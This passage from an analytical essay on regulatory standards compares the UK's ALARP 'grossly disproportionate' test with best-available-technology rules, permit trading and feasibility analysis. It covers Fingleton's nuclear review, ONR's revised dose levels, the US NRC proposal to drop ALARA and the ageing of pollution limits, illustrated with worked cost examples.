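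The UK government replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. The main text promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests keeping the term, but the annex promises instead to clarify the definition of proportionality, having regard to Fingleton's wording. The government also said that the change must not reduce the protection of workers and the public. It is hard to see how dropping "gross" could meet that condition, because it would affect decisions only by letting firms refuse measures that they now have to adopt. Ministers could answer that the money saved would buy more safety elsewhere, but the proposal does not require firms to spend it that way.

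Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers have raised other doubts. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) warns that treating caution as inefficiency could change the baseline regulators use to judge what is proportionate. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) points out that a new test could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act, and that ministers may need a new power from Parliament to introduce it.

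The government planned to consult in summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year. On 13 May, officials told campaign groups that there was still no definition of proportionality and that they were studying the effect on other industries, according to the minutes of the energy department's (DESNZ) *NGO Forum* (2026). The King's Speech that month announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave little detail.

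By September, the wider programme had made significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes the regulators' replies to the Chancellor, including revised guidance on safety cases, but does not mention a new definition of risk. It gives the end of 2027 as the target for the whole programme.

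The definition still appears to be outstanding in early December. ONR may change practice sooner, because it is revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The final version is due this month, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

### Evidence that would help

Regulators could test the estimates by pooling them. Suppose the operators of a thousand sites each put the yearly chance of a serious accident at one in 10,000. If they are right, the sites should have about one such accident between them in ten years. If there are ten, the estimates are almost certainly too low, though regulators could not tell this from any single site's record. Regulators could find out sooner by counting small failures. HSE has collected reports of offshore oil and gas leaks since the early 1990s, and analysts can compare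 these with the leak rates assumed in safety cases.

A regulator could measure how far self-interest distorts the figures by paying independent teams to analyse a sample of plants without seeing the owners' results. If the owners' estimates of risk were on average a third of the independent ones, a factor of 3 would correct the bias. If nuclear firms' estimates were too high, their factor should be smaller. Costs are easier to check, since the regulator can compare a firm's forecast with what it eventually paid.

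Parliament has to choose how much more a firm should pay to protect people who had no say in the risk, because such evidence cannot settle that question. Before changing the test, ministers could at least publish a list of measures that firms adopted only because the cost was not *grossly* disproportionate. If the list is short, removing "grossly" will save little money. The list may be hard to compile, because so few nuclear assessments put figures on both cost and risk.

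## Does a uniform technology standard waste money?

A BAT rule applies regardless of how much harm a site does. This avoids the uncertain accident estimates that make ALARP difficult to apply, but it also makes some sites, like the invented factory on the moor, spend a great deal to prevent very little harm. Critics and defenders of uniform rules both accept that this can happen, but they disagree about how much money real rules waste and whether regulators could run a more selective rule without losing as much in other ways.

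### Buying and selling permits

In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985, restated in 1988), the American law professors Ackerman and Stewart argued that BAT rules waste billions of dollars a year. A uniform rule ignores differences in what plants must pay to remove a tonne of pollution and in how much harm a tonne does from place to place. It requires too much control where pollution does little harm, and it may require too little in a crowded valley where stricter controls would be worth their cost.

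They also argued that regulators are harsher on new plants because those have no workers to lay off, so a firm may prefer to keep a dirty old plant running. And they argued that an agency that controls each pollutant as far as the industry can afford may have little time left for a more dangerous one that scientists identify later.

Ackerman and Stewart wanted the government to auction permits for a fixed amount of pollution in each region and let plants trade them. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes a year, and the government wants to halve the total. Cutting a tonne costs one plant £1,000 and the other £5,000. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, they spend £300,000 between them. If each instead starts with permits for 50 tonnes and can trade them, the first plant can cut all 100 of its tonnes for £100,000 and sell its permits to the second, which then cuts nothing. Total emissions still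 fall by half, at a third of the cost.

This saving leaves out the harm done by the pollution, which depends on where it is emitted. Suppose the plant that can cut pollution more cheaply is on the moor, where a tonne does £20 of harm, and the other is in the city, where a tonne does £6,000. Trading saves £200,000 in equipment, but the city gets 50 tonnes that the uniform rule would have removed, while the moor gets 50 fewer. Total harm rises by £299,000, which is more than the saving, so the uniform rule is better. Separate regional markets would prevent such a trade, but smaller markets also give plants fewer chances to save money.

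### The cost of running a selective rule

The cost of running tailored rules, which Latin warned about, can outweigh the savings once delay is included. Suppose that setting a separate limit for each of 1,000 plants would save them an average of £50,000 each, or £50 million in all. If each decision costs the agency and the firm a combined £30,000 in studies and lawyers' fees, the total is £30 million. If the extra work also delays the controls by two years, and each plant does £20,000 of avoidable harm a year, the delay adds £40 million of harm. Tailoring then loses £20 million overall, even if officials get every decision right.

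Ackerman and Stewart replied that under permit trading, EPA would no longer have to study the best technology for some 500 industries and defend its conclusions in court, because managers would decide whether to clean up or buy permits. EPA would need to add up the pollution that existing permits allow, run the auctions, register who owns each permit, and penalise plants that exceed theirs.

They also argued that regulators were not enforcing BAT rules well. When government auditors examined 921 major air polluters that officials had classed as compliant, they found 200 violating their permits. They estimated that permit auctions could raise more than $6 billion a year, when EPA's operating budget was $1.3 billion. An agency that depended on this money would have a strong reason to catch violators, since polluters won't pay much for permits if they can easily pollute without them.

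Their reply deals with only half of the problem, because a permit market can show which plants can cut pollution cheaply but not where pollution does the most harm. To make permit prices reflect that harm, officials need the local estimates that Latin thought they could rarely make.

Cole and Grossman argue that trading is not always more efficient than direct regulation. One possible reason is that trading can need more monitoring. An inspector can often check a technology standard with occasional readings, but a permit market requires every tonne of emissions to be counted. If this adds £40,000 of monitoring costs at each of 100 plants, trading has to save more than £4 million elsewhere to be cheaper overall.

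Lead in petrol suited trading unusually well. In the 1980s the EPA let refiners buy and sell rights to add lead while it phased lead out. Each refiner reported the lead content of its petrol every quarter, and about three-quarters of refiners traded. Ackerman and Stewart expected the scheme to save hundreds of millions of dollars compared with a uniform rule. Factory emissions suit trading less well because they are harder to measure and it matters more where they are released.

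### What an industry can afford

Several American BAT rules and American workplace safety law follow the feasibility principle, under which regulators tighten a standard as far as the industry can bear. *Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman, 2016) explains that courts have allowed standards that would ruin some weak firms, as long as the standards do not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the whole industry.

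Masur and Posner (2010) argued in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that this approach regulates both too much and too little, and has no moral justification. It ties people's protection to the profits of whoever endangers them. For example, suppose two industries can't raise their prices, and each can spend 40% of its profit on pollution control before many plants close.

| | Profitable industry | Struggling industry |
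|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | £100 million | £5 million |
| Expected deaths a year from its pollution | 1 | 20 |
| Yearly cost of eliminating the pollution | £40 million | £20 million |
| Most it can afford | £40 million | £2 million |
| Deaths prevented under an affordability rule | 1 | 2 |

The profitable industry spends £40 million to prevent one death. The struggling industry could prevent a death for every £1 million it spends, but the rule lets it stop after preventing two. Together they spend £42 million to prevent three deaths.

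Cost-benefit analysis that values preventing a death at £2 million would leave the profitable industry alone and require the struggling one to eliminate its pollution. The struggling industry couldn't afford to, so it would close. Closure would prevent all 20 deaths a year, a benefit of £40 million, and lose £5 million in annual profit. It would be worthwhile unless workers and customers lost more than £35 million a year. If there are 1,000 workers and customers can easily buy elsewhere, the workers would have to lose the equivalent of more than £35,000 a year each, on average, for closure not to be worthwhile.

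Masur and Posner also found practical problems. An agency can change the result by defining the industry more broadly or narrowly. The order of its rules also matters, because an industry that has just paid for cleaner water has less left to spend on cleaner air. And an agency that counts plant closures may miscount lost jobs, since a firm can close a plant and move its workers to another, or dismiss workers without closing a plant.

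The criticism applies less to rules that ignore affordability, such as the American minimum standard for hazardous air pollutants, which is based on the cleanest 12% of plants. But this standard doesn't direct money to the places with the most harm either.

### Ten dollars on a television

Driesen, whose defence of the feasibility principle Masur and Posner had criticised, replied in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). Suppose a rule costs an industry $10 million and saves one worker from dying painfully of cancer. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, the price of each rises by $10. Driesen would adopt the rule, because nobody suffers much from paying $10 more. If the same $10 million would shut much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, Driesen thinks a regulator could reasonably refuse. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis usually treats the two cases alike,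 because the total cost is the same.

Driesen accuses Masur and Posner of assuming their conclusion. They define too much regulation as regulation whose costs exceed its benefits, so any rule other than cost-benefit analysis must fail their test. They also treat the harm of unemployment as temporary, but Driesen cites research finding that people who lose their jobs remain less satisfied with life even after finding new ones. By contrast, there is little evidence that buying more goods makes people happier once they have enough to live on.

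Driesen agrees that agencies have often done feasibility analysis badly, but argues that the same flaws affect cost-benefit analysis. An analyst who wants to count the hardship of unemployment has to predict closures with either method. Cost-benefit analysis also requires estimating deaths and pricing them.

The charge of circular reasoning is fair, but the example of the two industries doesn't depend on circular reasoning. Someone who refuses to put any price on life may still think it better to prevent 20 deaths than three. Driesen could answer that closing the struggling industry would gravely harm its workers, though Ackerman and Stewart would compensate them instead of letting the pollution continue. Another possible answer is that where several industries add to the same pollution, regulators can be lenient with the poor one and make up for it by being strict with the rich one. That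 doesn't work here, because the profitable industry causes only one death to begin with.

Small costs also add up. A household can ignore one rule that adds $10 to its bills, but not 500 such rules. Driesen accepts that legislators should look back at the total cost of whole programmes, but maintains that an agency can ignore widely spread costs when it makes a single rule.

Waisman defends feasibility on grounds of fairness, using a 2006 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency. The rule limited hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of workplace air. On one plausible set of assumptions, a limit of 10 micrograms would have best balanced costs and benefits. The stricter limit lowered a worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. At OSHA's value of $6.8 million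 for a death avoided, that reduction is worth more than $4,000 to each worker. The extra cost was $112 million, which Waisman expects millions of consumers to share at less than $100 each.

If the $112 million is a yearly cost, as the risk is a yearly risk, the stricter limit's benefits equal its cost at about 26,000 workers. With fewer workers, the limit fails a cost-benefit test, although each worker gains just as much. Waisman thinks it unfair to refuse a worker such a large reduction in risk because too few colleagues share the danger. An economist might reply that the same $112 million could protect more people elsewhere, but OSHA had no power to collect the money from chromium users and spend it that way.

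Waisman would let an industry reduce risk only as far as it can afford, provided the industry is, on balance, good for society. An industry that kills 20 people a year to earn £5 million might well fail that test.

### Fish in the cooling water

Congress can also write a BAT rule that lets an agency compare costs with benefits. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that the "best technology available" clause of the Clean Water Act allows this. The clause covers power stations' cooling-water intakes, which crush fish against screens and suck smaller creatures into the plant. Closed-cycle cooling, which reuses the same water, can cut these losses by up to 98%. EPA required new plants to meet that standard but exempted large existing ones, for which it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, roughly nine times as much as the rule EPA chose. An existing plant could also get a looser limit if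 its costs were "significantly greater" than the benefits at its site.

Environmental groups sued, and an appeals court held that the Act did not allow EPA to compare costs with benefits. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009). Even the environmental groups had conceded that EPA need not make the industry spend billions to save one more fish. Whether an agency may weigh costs against benefits still depends on the wording of its statute. In 1981 the Court had held that OSHA could not use cost-benefit analysis to set limits on toxic materials, because the law required it to protect workers as far as "feasible".

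Justice Breyer, who agreed only in part, raised an issue similar to the British dispute over the word "gross". For about thirty years EPA had excused plants from costs "wholly disproportionate" to the benefits. Now it was excusing them from costs "significantly greater" than the benefits, and Breyer wanted it to explain the change. Justice Stevens, one of three dissenters, objected that EPA had put a money value on only 1.8% of the affected fish and shellfish, the ones that people catch, an omission that makes protection look more wasteful than it is.

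Dorf (2009), in *Why the Supreme Court Decision Upholding Cost-Benefit Analysis Under the Clean Water Act*, warned against reading the ruling as a judgment on BAT rules in general. That seems right, since the Court decided only what EPA was allowed to do. EPA used that discretion in 2014, when it issued a new rule letting permit authorities choose the controls to protect small creatures at each plant.

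### Savings on paper and in practice

Ackerman and Stewart took their estimates of waste from computer simulations. Each study modelled the polluters in one area and compared the cost of a traditional rule with the cheapest way of reaching the same goal. Of twelve studies of air pollution, seven found that the traditional rule cost more than four times as much as the cheapest solution. Four found that it cost about 75% more, and one found that it cost 7% more. Three studies of water pollution found smaller differences, mostly between 12% and 60%. Ackerman and Stewart calculated that if trading cut costs by only a third, the United States would save more than $15 billion of the $50 billion a year it spent on controlling air and water pollution.

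The simulations compare a real type of rule with a perfect market, which is the kind of comparison Latin objected to. The water studies modeled a rule that made every polluter cut by the same percentage, which is cruder than BAT. Most of the models also ignored equipment that firms had already bought, which exaggerates the short-term saving. Ackerman and Stewart expected larger savings in the long run, because trading would encourage innovation.

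The study that found an excess cost of only 7% covered Los Angeles, where the air was so bad that nearly every plant had to cut emissions almost as far as possible. Plants in that position have few spare reductions to sell. Trading therefore saves most when the goal is moderate, and a BAT rule meant to achieve the lowest possible emissions may waste less money, compared with trading, than the simulations suggest.

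Better evidence came from the American market in sulphur dioxide permits for power stations, which opened in 1995. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated each plant's costs from its records. It projected that trading would save $700 million to $800 million a year in the long run, compared with a well-designed uniform limit on emission rates. But power companies had missed most of the possible gains in the first two years. Costs had fallen mainly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper and methods had improved, and plants were free to use them. A uniform emission limit that let plants choose their own method would have achieved part of the same saving.

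*The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2018) estimates that in 2002, when the market was well established, trading saved only about $200 million compared with a uniform standard. It also estimates that health damage was more than $2 billion higher than if every plant had emitted only what its own permits allowed, because trading had moved emissions towards the crowded eastern states. The two figures use different comparisons, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. But the example of the moor and the city was realistic, and a market that ignores location can add more in health damage than it saves in compliance costs.

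There is also evidence that regulators often require too little pollution reduction. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2020), in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, used a rule that makes new plants in America's polluted areas pay existing ones to cut their emissions. The prices paid roughly equal the cost of removing another ton. In most regions, the benefit of removing that ton was more than ten times the price, though in at least one market it was less than the price. This supports the complaint that the law requires too little spending where pollution matters most. It doesn't show that uniformity is the cause, since a stricter uniform rule would also have removed some of those tons.

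### American rivers

The best-known study of the Clean Water Act is David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro's *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019). Using 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 sites, they found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. To estimate how much of this was due to the Act, they looked at 35,000 federal grants for city sewage works and compared the water upstream and downstream before and after each grant. The grants made rivers cleaner for about 25 miles downstream, and each mile made fit for fishing cost roughly $1.5 million a year. The total value of homes near those rivers rose, but only by about a quarter of what the grants cost.

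This result measures a programme of grants, so it is very weak evidence about the limits that the Act placed on factories, though critics of technology standards sometimes cite it against them. House prices also leave out benefits to people who visit a river but live elsewhere, and health benefits that buyers don't know about. Keiser, Catherine Kling and Shapiro later reviewed about 20 evaluations of American water policies and found that benefits were 37% of costs in the median study. They concluded that it was unclear whether the policies cost more than they were worth or the studies had missed too many benefits.

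Patrick Flynn and Michelle Marcus (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of a technology standard in *A Watershed Moment*. The Clean Water Act set a minimum level of treatment for city sewage works, which some already met. Pollution fell only downstream of the works that had to upgrade, and babies born there were on average 8 grams heavier after the works received a grant. This is good evidence that the required upgrade cleaned the water, though the effect on babies was small. The study does not show whether the money would have done more good if officials had chosen which works to upgrade by the number of people downstream.

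### European power stations

Between 2004 and 2015, sulphur dioxide and dust emissions from Europe's large combustion plants fell by roughly three-quarters or more, and nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about half. These reductions came before the binding BAT limits of 2017, which existing plants had until 2021 to meet. An earlier directive had set fixed limits for such plants, and some owners closed theirs instead of upgrading.

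Later falls in emissions are also hard to attribute to BAT because coal-fired generation in the European Union roughly halved between 2015 and 2020, as wind and solar power grew and carbon permits became more expensive. A power station that closes because it can't compete with wind farms stops emitting nitrogen oxides, whatever its permit requires. Total emissions after 2021 therefore cannot show what the limits achieved. Emissions per unit of fuel burned are a better measure, though some owners may have fitted catalysts because they expected the limit or because national law already required them.

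### How to measure the waste

Researchers could compare coal plants that emitted slightly more than the new limit with plants that already emitted slightly less. Under a limit of 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides, a plant at 170 had to improve and a plant at 140 did not, but both faced the same coal and carbon prices. If emissions per unit of fuel fell much further at the plants above the limit, the limit was probably responsible. Dividing what the owners spent by the tonnes removed would then give the cost per tonne.

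The next step would be to estimate the harm a tonne of pollution does at each site, from the wind and the number of people living downwind. If a fifth of the money went to plants where the benefit was less than a tenth of the cost, exempting those plants would be worth considering. If few plants had benefits that low relative to their costs, a uniform rule would waste little money.

Regulators would also have to measure what exemptions cost. For the exemptions that European authorities already grant, researchers could add up the staff time, consultants' fees and months of delay for each application, including unsuccessful ones, and compare the total with the money the exemptions saved. As with ALARP, independent analysts could repeat a sample of the firms' calculations.

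Comparing whole legal systems is less promising. Morag-Levine (2024), in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards in American and European Air Pollution Law*, finds that European air pollution law generally favours uniform standards and American law favours standards tailored to local conditions. But Europe and America also differ in their fuels, the age of their plants and how close people live to them, so a difference in results would be weak evidence of the effect of uniformity. A country that allowed exemptions in some regions before others would provide a fairer test.

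## Do the rules tighten without limit or fall behind?

A filter that one nuclear site fits as an extra can become a requirement at the next, even though the danger there is no greater. Critics call this a ratchet and blame it on ALARP and its radiation counterpart, ALARA. BAT rules should tighten too, since the benchmark is meant to rise whenever the best plants improve, but regulators have left many BAT limits unchanged for decades.

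### One filter, ten plants

Suppose the owner of a planned nuclear plant proposes a ventilation system without a certain filter, and an inspector asks why. The filter costs £2 million and would bring £50,000 of benefit, so ALARP would not require it even at a factor of 10. But proving this would take months of engineers' time and delay the project, at a total cost of £5 million. The standard can then tighten in four steps:

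1. The owner fits the filter, because that is £3 million cheaper than arguing.
2. The plant's safety case now describes the filter, and engineers and inspectors elsewhere come to regard it as relevant good practice.
3. The owner of the next plant must fit the filter or explain its absence, which is harder now that a similar plant has one.
4. That owner fits it too, perhaps with another extra to settle a different question, and the third plant starts from the longer list.

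Once ten plants have fitted the filter, the industry has spent £20 million for £500,000 of benefit. Each owner made a sensible choice, and no inspector ordered anyone to fit it.

Some tightening is justified, for example when a measure becomes cheaper. The complaint about a ratchet applies only where rules tighten while the cost, the risk and the evidence all stay the same.

Fingleton found this in British nuclear regulation. The latest reactor design and its safety case can raise the level of relevant good practice. Firms and inspectors often treat that level as mandatory, so demands grow "with no clear link to an increase in risk". Officially, good practice is only a starting point, but the UK government's report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety states that licensees "must demonstrate that they are meeting relevant good practice". Fingleton makes the same complaint about environmental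 guidance on BAT, which is unsurprising because the nuclear version of BAT uses almost the same test as ALARP.

### The 230-metre ramp

Two of Fingleton's cases concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that British regulators assessed in the 2010s. Its used-fuel pool is on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of its type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a rule at Sizewell B that limits lifts to 30 centimetres, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included double lifting gear and a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. Some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, so the standard did not tighten, but the argument took a lot of time and money.

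In the other case, the designers gave way. They added high-efficiency filters to two exhaust systems, which reduced emissions by about one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. For a member of the public, that is 0.0001 millisieverts a year. Regulators assume that each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If the filters spared 10,000 people that dose every year for 60 years, they would prevent 0.003 expected deaths. At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would justify spending about £60,000. Fingleton calls the change expensive but gives no price.

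Firms comply for reasons besides the effort of arguing. Inspectors will sometimes say that a proposal is not good enough but won't say what would be. Firms new to Britain worry that resisting will damage their reputation with the regulator. Many firms also lack the experts to design an alternative or the figures to defend one. Their suppliers add further precautions based on guesses about what inspectors want.

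Resisting can save money and time. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility. Fingleton's cases come from evidence that firms and others gave in confidence, so outsiders can't check most of them. They are good evidence that firms sometimes buy protection of almost no value, but they don't show how much of a British reactor's cost comes from such protection.

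### A fiftieth of a millisievert

Until this year's review, ONR's objective for a person living near a nuclear site was a dose of no more than 0.02 mSv a year in normal operation. ONR derived it by dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year by the 0.005% risk that each millisievert adds. The 0.005% figure comes from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds risk in proportion to its size.

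The same model gives the risk from other doses, including the 0.1 mSv that ONR now proposes instead.

| Dose | mSv | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| ONR's old objective, per year | 0.02 | 1 in 1 million |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 1 in 250,000 |
| ONR's proposed level, per year | 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average person in Britain, all sources, per year | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
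| Average person in Cornwall, all sources, per year | 8.3 | 1 in 2,400 |

Fingleton thinks an objective more than a hundred times below the dose people receive anyway is far too strict. But Cornwall's radiation comes from natural radon, and a natural risk is a weak reason for letting a company add another. The comparison does suggest that reducing the dose from 0.04 to 0.02 mSv is a poor use of money if the same money could ventilate houses in Cornwall.

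A strict objective is not proof of a ratchet either, because the calculation gives 0.02 however clean the plants are. Better evidence comes from 2006, when ONR's predecessor lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. In effect, a regulator working under ALARP had based its targets on what plants already achieved, as a regulator would under a BAT rule.

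ONR's defenders answer that the objectives only marked the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more, and that a lower objective therefore obliged nobody to do anything. But ONR also described the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and firms designed their plants to meet them, as engineers are likely to do when a regulator's guidance calls something an "objective".

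### Telling inspectors to stop

The government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in March, as ONR recounts in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). One was that ministers should define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry and direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to. Fingleton considered but rejected an absolute cut-off, or "safe harbour".

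ONR (2026) published a draft of its new safety assessment principles on 27 July. The draft replaces the objectives with "regulatory focus levels", which ONR says are not targets for firms. Once a plant meets a level, inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements". One level for people off the site rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the level for employees who don't work with radiation rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Another level for people off the site rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

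By the old calculation, 0.1 mSv carries five times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable. ONR based the figure on the doses around existing and modern plants, how accurately anyone can measure them, and the legal duty to restrict exposure. It offers no new estimate of the danger. The regulator tightened its targets in 2006 and is now loosening them, both times without a change in the estimated risk.

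The legal duty stays the same, so a firm must still make any reasonably practicable improvement below 0.1 mSv, but it is doubtful that it will do so unless an inspector asks. Suppose a plant with 1,000 neighbours could keep their dose at 0.03 mSv instead of 0.1 by spending £5,000 a year. That would prevent 0.0035 expected deaths a year, valued at £7,000, so even ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies it. Under the draft, no inspector should ask for it. The loss at one such site is small and may be worth accepting if inspectors use the time to find something more dangerous.

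ONR has since published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. According to a summary that appeared with Wangmo's article, the policy emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. It also lists where inspectors may look for good practice, from official codes to other industries and other countries. Fingleton also wanted firms to borrow from other industries. But a longer list of sources could tighten requirements further if inspectors take the strictest practice from each.

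The 0.1 mSv figure may be temporary, even if it stays in the final version due this month. The government has asked an expert panel to examine what nuclear risk is tolerable, and ONR intends to update its risk framework when it has the panel's findings.

### The American proposal to drop ALARA

The United States may go further. Since the 1970s, nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories there have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. In the proposed rule, the NRC describes a ratchet much like Fingleton's, in which the test of reasonableness gradually became an expectation that operators use every available way of reducing the dose, however small the reduction.

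The NRC used to defend ALARA against this charge. Petitioners asked it in 2015 to abandon the principle. It refused, saying that operators had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach an absolute minimum. It still interprets ALARA this way, but now thinks that clarifying the point would not be enough. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

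Under the proposed "graded approach", rising doses would trigger specified precautions. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the NRC's example, in which workers would get radiation training if their expected dose was 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring if it was 5 mSv. The yearly limit for workers stays at 50 mSv, but a worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year if their five-year average stayed below 50 mSv.

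For radioactive releases, the level at which an operator has to consider corrective action would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC puts the chance of a fatal cancer from 70 years of exposure at 0.04% at the current level and 0.09% at the proposed one. Above the new level, operators would have to consider only corrections that a cost-benefit analysis supports. If the analysis supported none, they could propose a looser level, below 1 mSv a year.

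The NRC (2026) maintains that it is not lowering the standard of safety, because the dose limits are "well below levels associated with known health effects". The proposed rule makes that claim hard to accept in the case of workers. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that if there is a safe threshold for cancer, it is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers. The NRC also keeps the linear model, because it found no alternative that scientists agree on. If the model is right, a shield that cuts a worker's yearly dose from 40 to 20 mSv removes a one-in-1,000 risk of fatal cancer each year. The NRC is still working out the precautions that would determine whether an operator had to fit the shield.

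Two health physicists interviewed by Nuclear News had mixed views. Nicole Martinez favours the graded approach but would start individual monitoring at 1 mSv, and doubts that extending the yearly limit makes sense without tracking a worker's lifetime dose. Martinez also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. Amir Bahadori agrees that people have consistently misread ALARA, but calls the expected savings "quite small".

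The NRC estimates that industry would save $9.5 million a year, and federal and state regulators about $1 million. Across all the country's reactors and other users of radioactive material, that is very little if ALARA has been as burdensome as its critics say. The NRC did not quantify every effect, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects companies designing new reactors to benefit most, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding*. Existing plants have already paid for their shielding and may keep their programmes as they are.

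A paper from Idaho National Laboratory, which favours dropping ALARA, reported that 58% of the people monitored at commercial reactors in 2022 had no measurable dose. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the laboratory's team calls the system "overly effective". But if operators achieved this cheaply, it is a success, so we can't settle the argument from this figure without knowing the cost of each reduction.

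Comments closed on 31 August, after the NRC refused requests for more time. As of September, the NRC planned to issue the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and laboratories, has already stopped using ALARA.

### Limits from 1982

American water pollution limits, by contrast, have fallen behind. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its national limits for each industry at least every five years and to revise them where appropriate. In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, found that about two-thirds of these limits were more than 30 years old. The limits for oil refineries date from the 1980s and don't cover selenium, an element that deforms fish, though a state may add a selenium limit to a refinery's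 permit.

An old limit is out of date only if treatment has improved much since it was set, as it clearly had for waste water from coal-fired power stations. EPA's 1982 limits assumed that the stations would hold this water in ponds until the solids sank. Dissolved arsenic, mercury and selenium do not sink, and the amount in the water grew as stations fitted scrubbers, which move pollution from the flue gas into water. Other treatments had long been in use by the time EPA revised the limits in 2015, but it still kept ponds as the "best available technology" for some of the waste. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2019, comparing it to Apple unveiling a new iMac that turned out to be a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. Later administrations have loosened, tightened and postponed the new limits.

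EPA's method of choosing which limits to revise made this more likely. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA first ranked industries by the hazard of their discharges and mostly considered new treatment methods only for those near the top. EPA could therefore miss much better technology available to a lower-ranked industry. It was using harm to decide which industries' technology to review, even though Congress had based these limits on technology so that EPA would not have to measure harm first.

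European standards have also aged. The European Commission did not adopt binding conclusions to replace its 2005 reference document for slaughterhouses until December 2023, or the one for foundries, also from 2005, until 2024. Existing plants then have four years to comply, so a foundry may operate until 2028 under a permit based on what good foundries did more than twenty years earlier.

ALARP can compensate for old guidance, at least in law, because a firm must do what is reasonably practicable now. British nuclear operators also review each plant against modern standards about every ten years. But an employer who relies on an old code of practice and an inspector with nothing newer to cite may both leave things as they are.

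### Old plants and hidden improvements

A strict standard for new plants can increase pollution by keeping old ones open. Suppose an old plant costs £50 million a year to run and emits 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant. A replacement would cost £45 million a year, including construction, and emit 400 tonnes. Regulators then require new plants to fit equipment that lowers emissions to 50 tonnes but adds £8 million a year. The replacement now costs £53 million, so the owner keeps the old plant. The rule was meant to cut emissions by 350 tonnes a year, but they are 600 tonnes higher than they would have been without it.

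The American Clean Air Act created this incentive in the 1970s by setting strict limits for new power stations and leaving many old ones to the states. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 electric utilities and reported in 1993 that the stricter rules had led them to keep old plants longer. They did not find a statistically significant increase in emissions as a result, so the effect on air pollution may have been smaller than the example suggests.

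The nuclear ratchet can have a similar effect across technologies. One of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point in Somerset should produce about 12 terawatt hours a year. Generating that much electricity from gas would release 4.8 million tonnes of carbon, by Fingleton's figures. If extra safety measures delay such a reactor by a year, gas plants may fill the gap, and their fumes also harm people. ONR can't count this harm when it decides whether a measure is reasonably practicable. Fingleton wants ministers to consider it when they define tolerable risk.

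BAT rules also give firms a reason to hide how far they can cut emissions, since officials may make a lower figure compulsory once a plant reports it. It is hard to know how often firms keep quiet for this reason, but two disputes in the car industry are documented. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

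### Standards that forced invention

Some standards have required more than any firm could do at the time. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut two of the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within five years. The companies protested that they couldn't, and EPA gave them an extra year with weaker interim limits. Even the interim limits were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which few engineers had thought practical for ordinary cars in 1970. The full reductions eventually came, as much as six years late.

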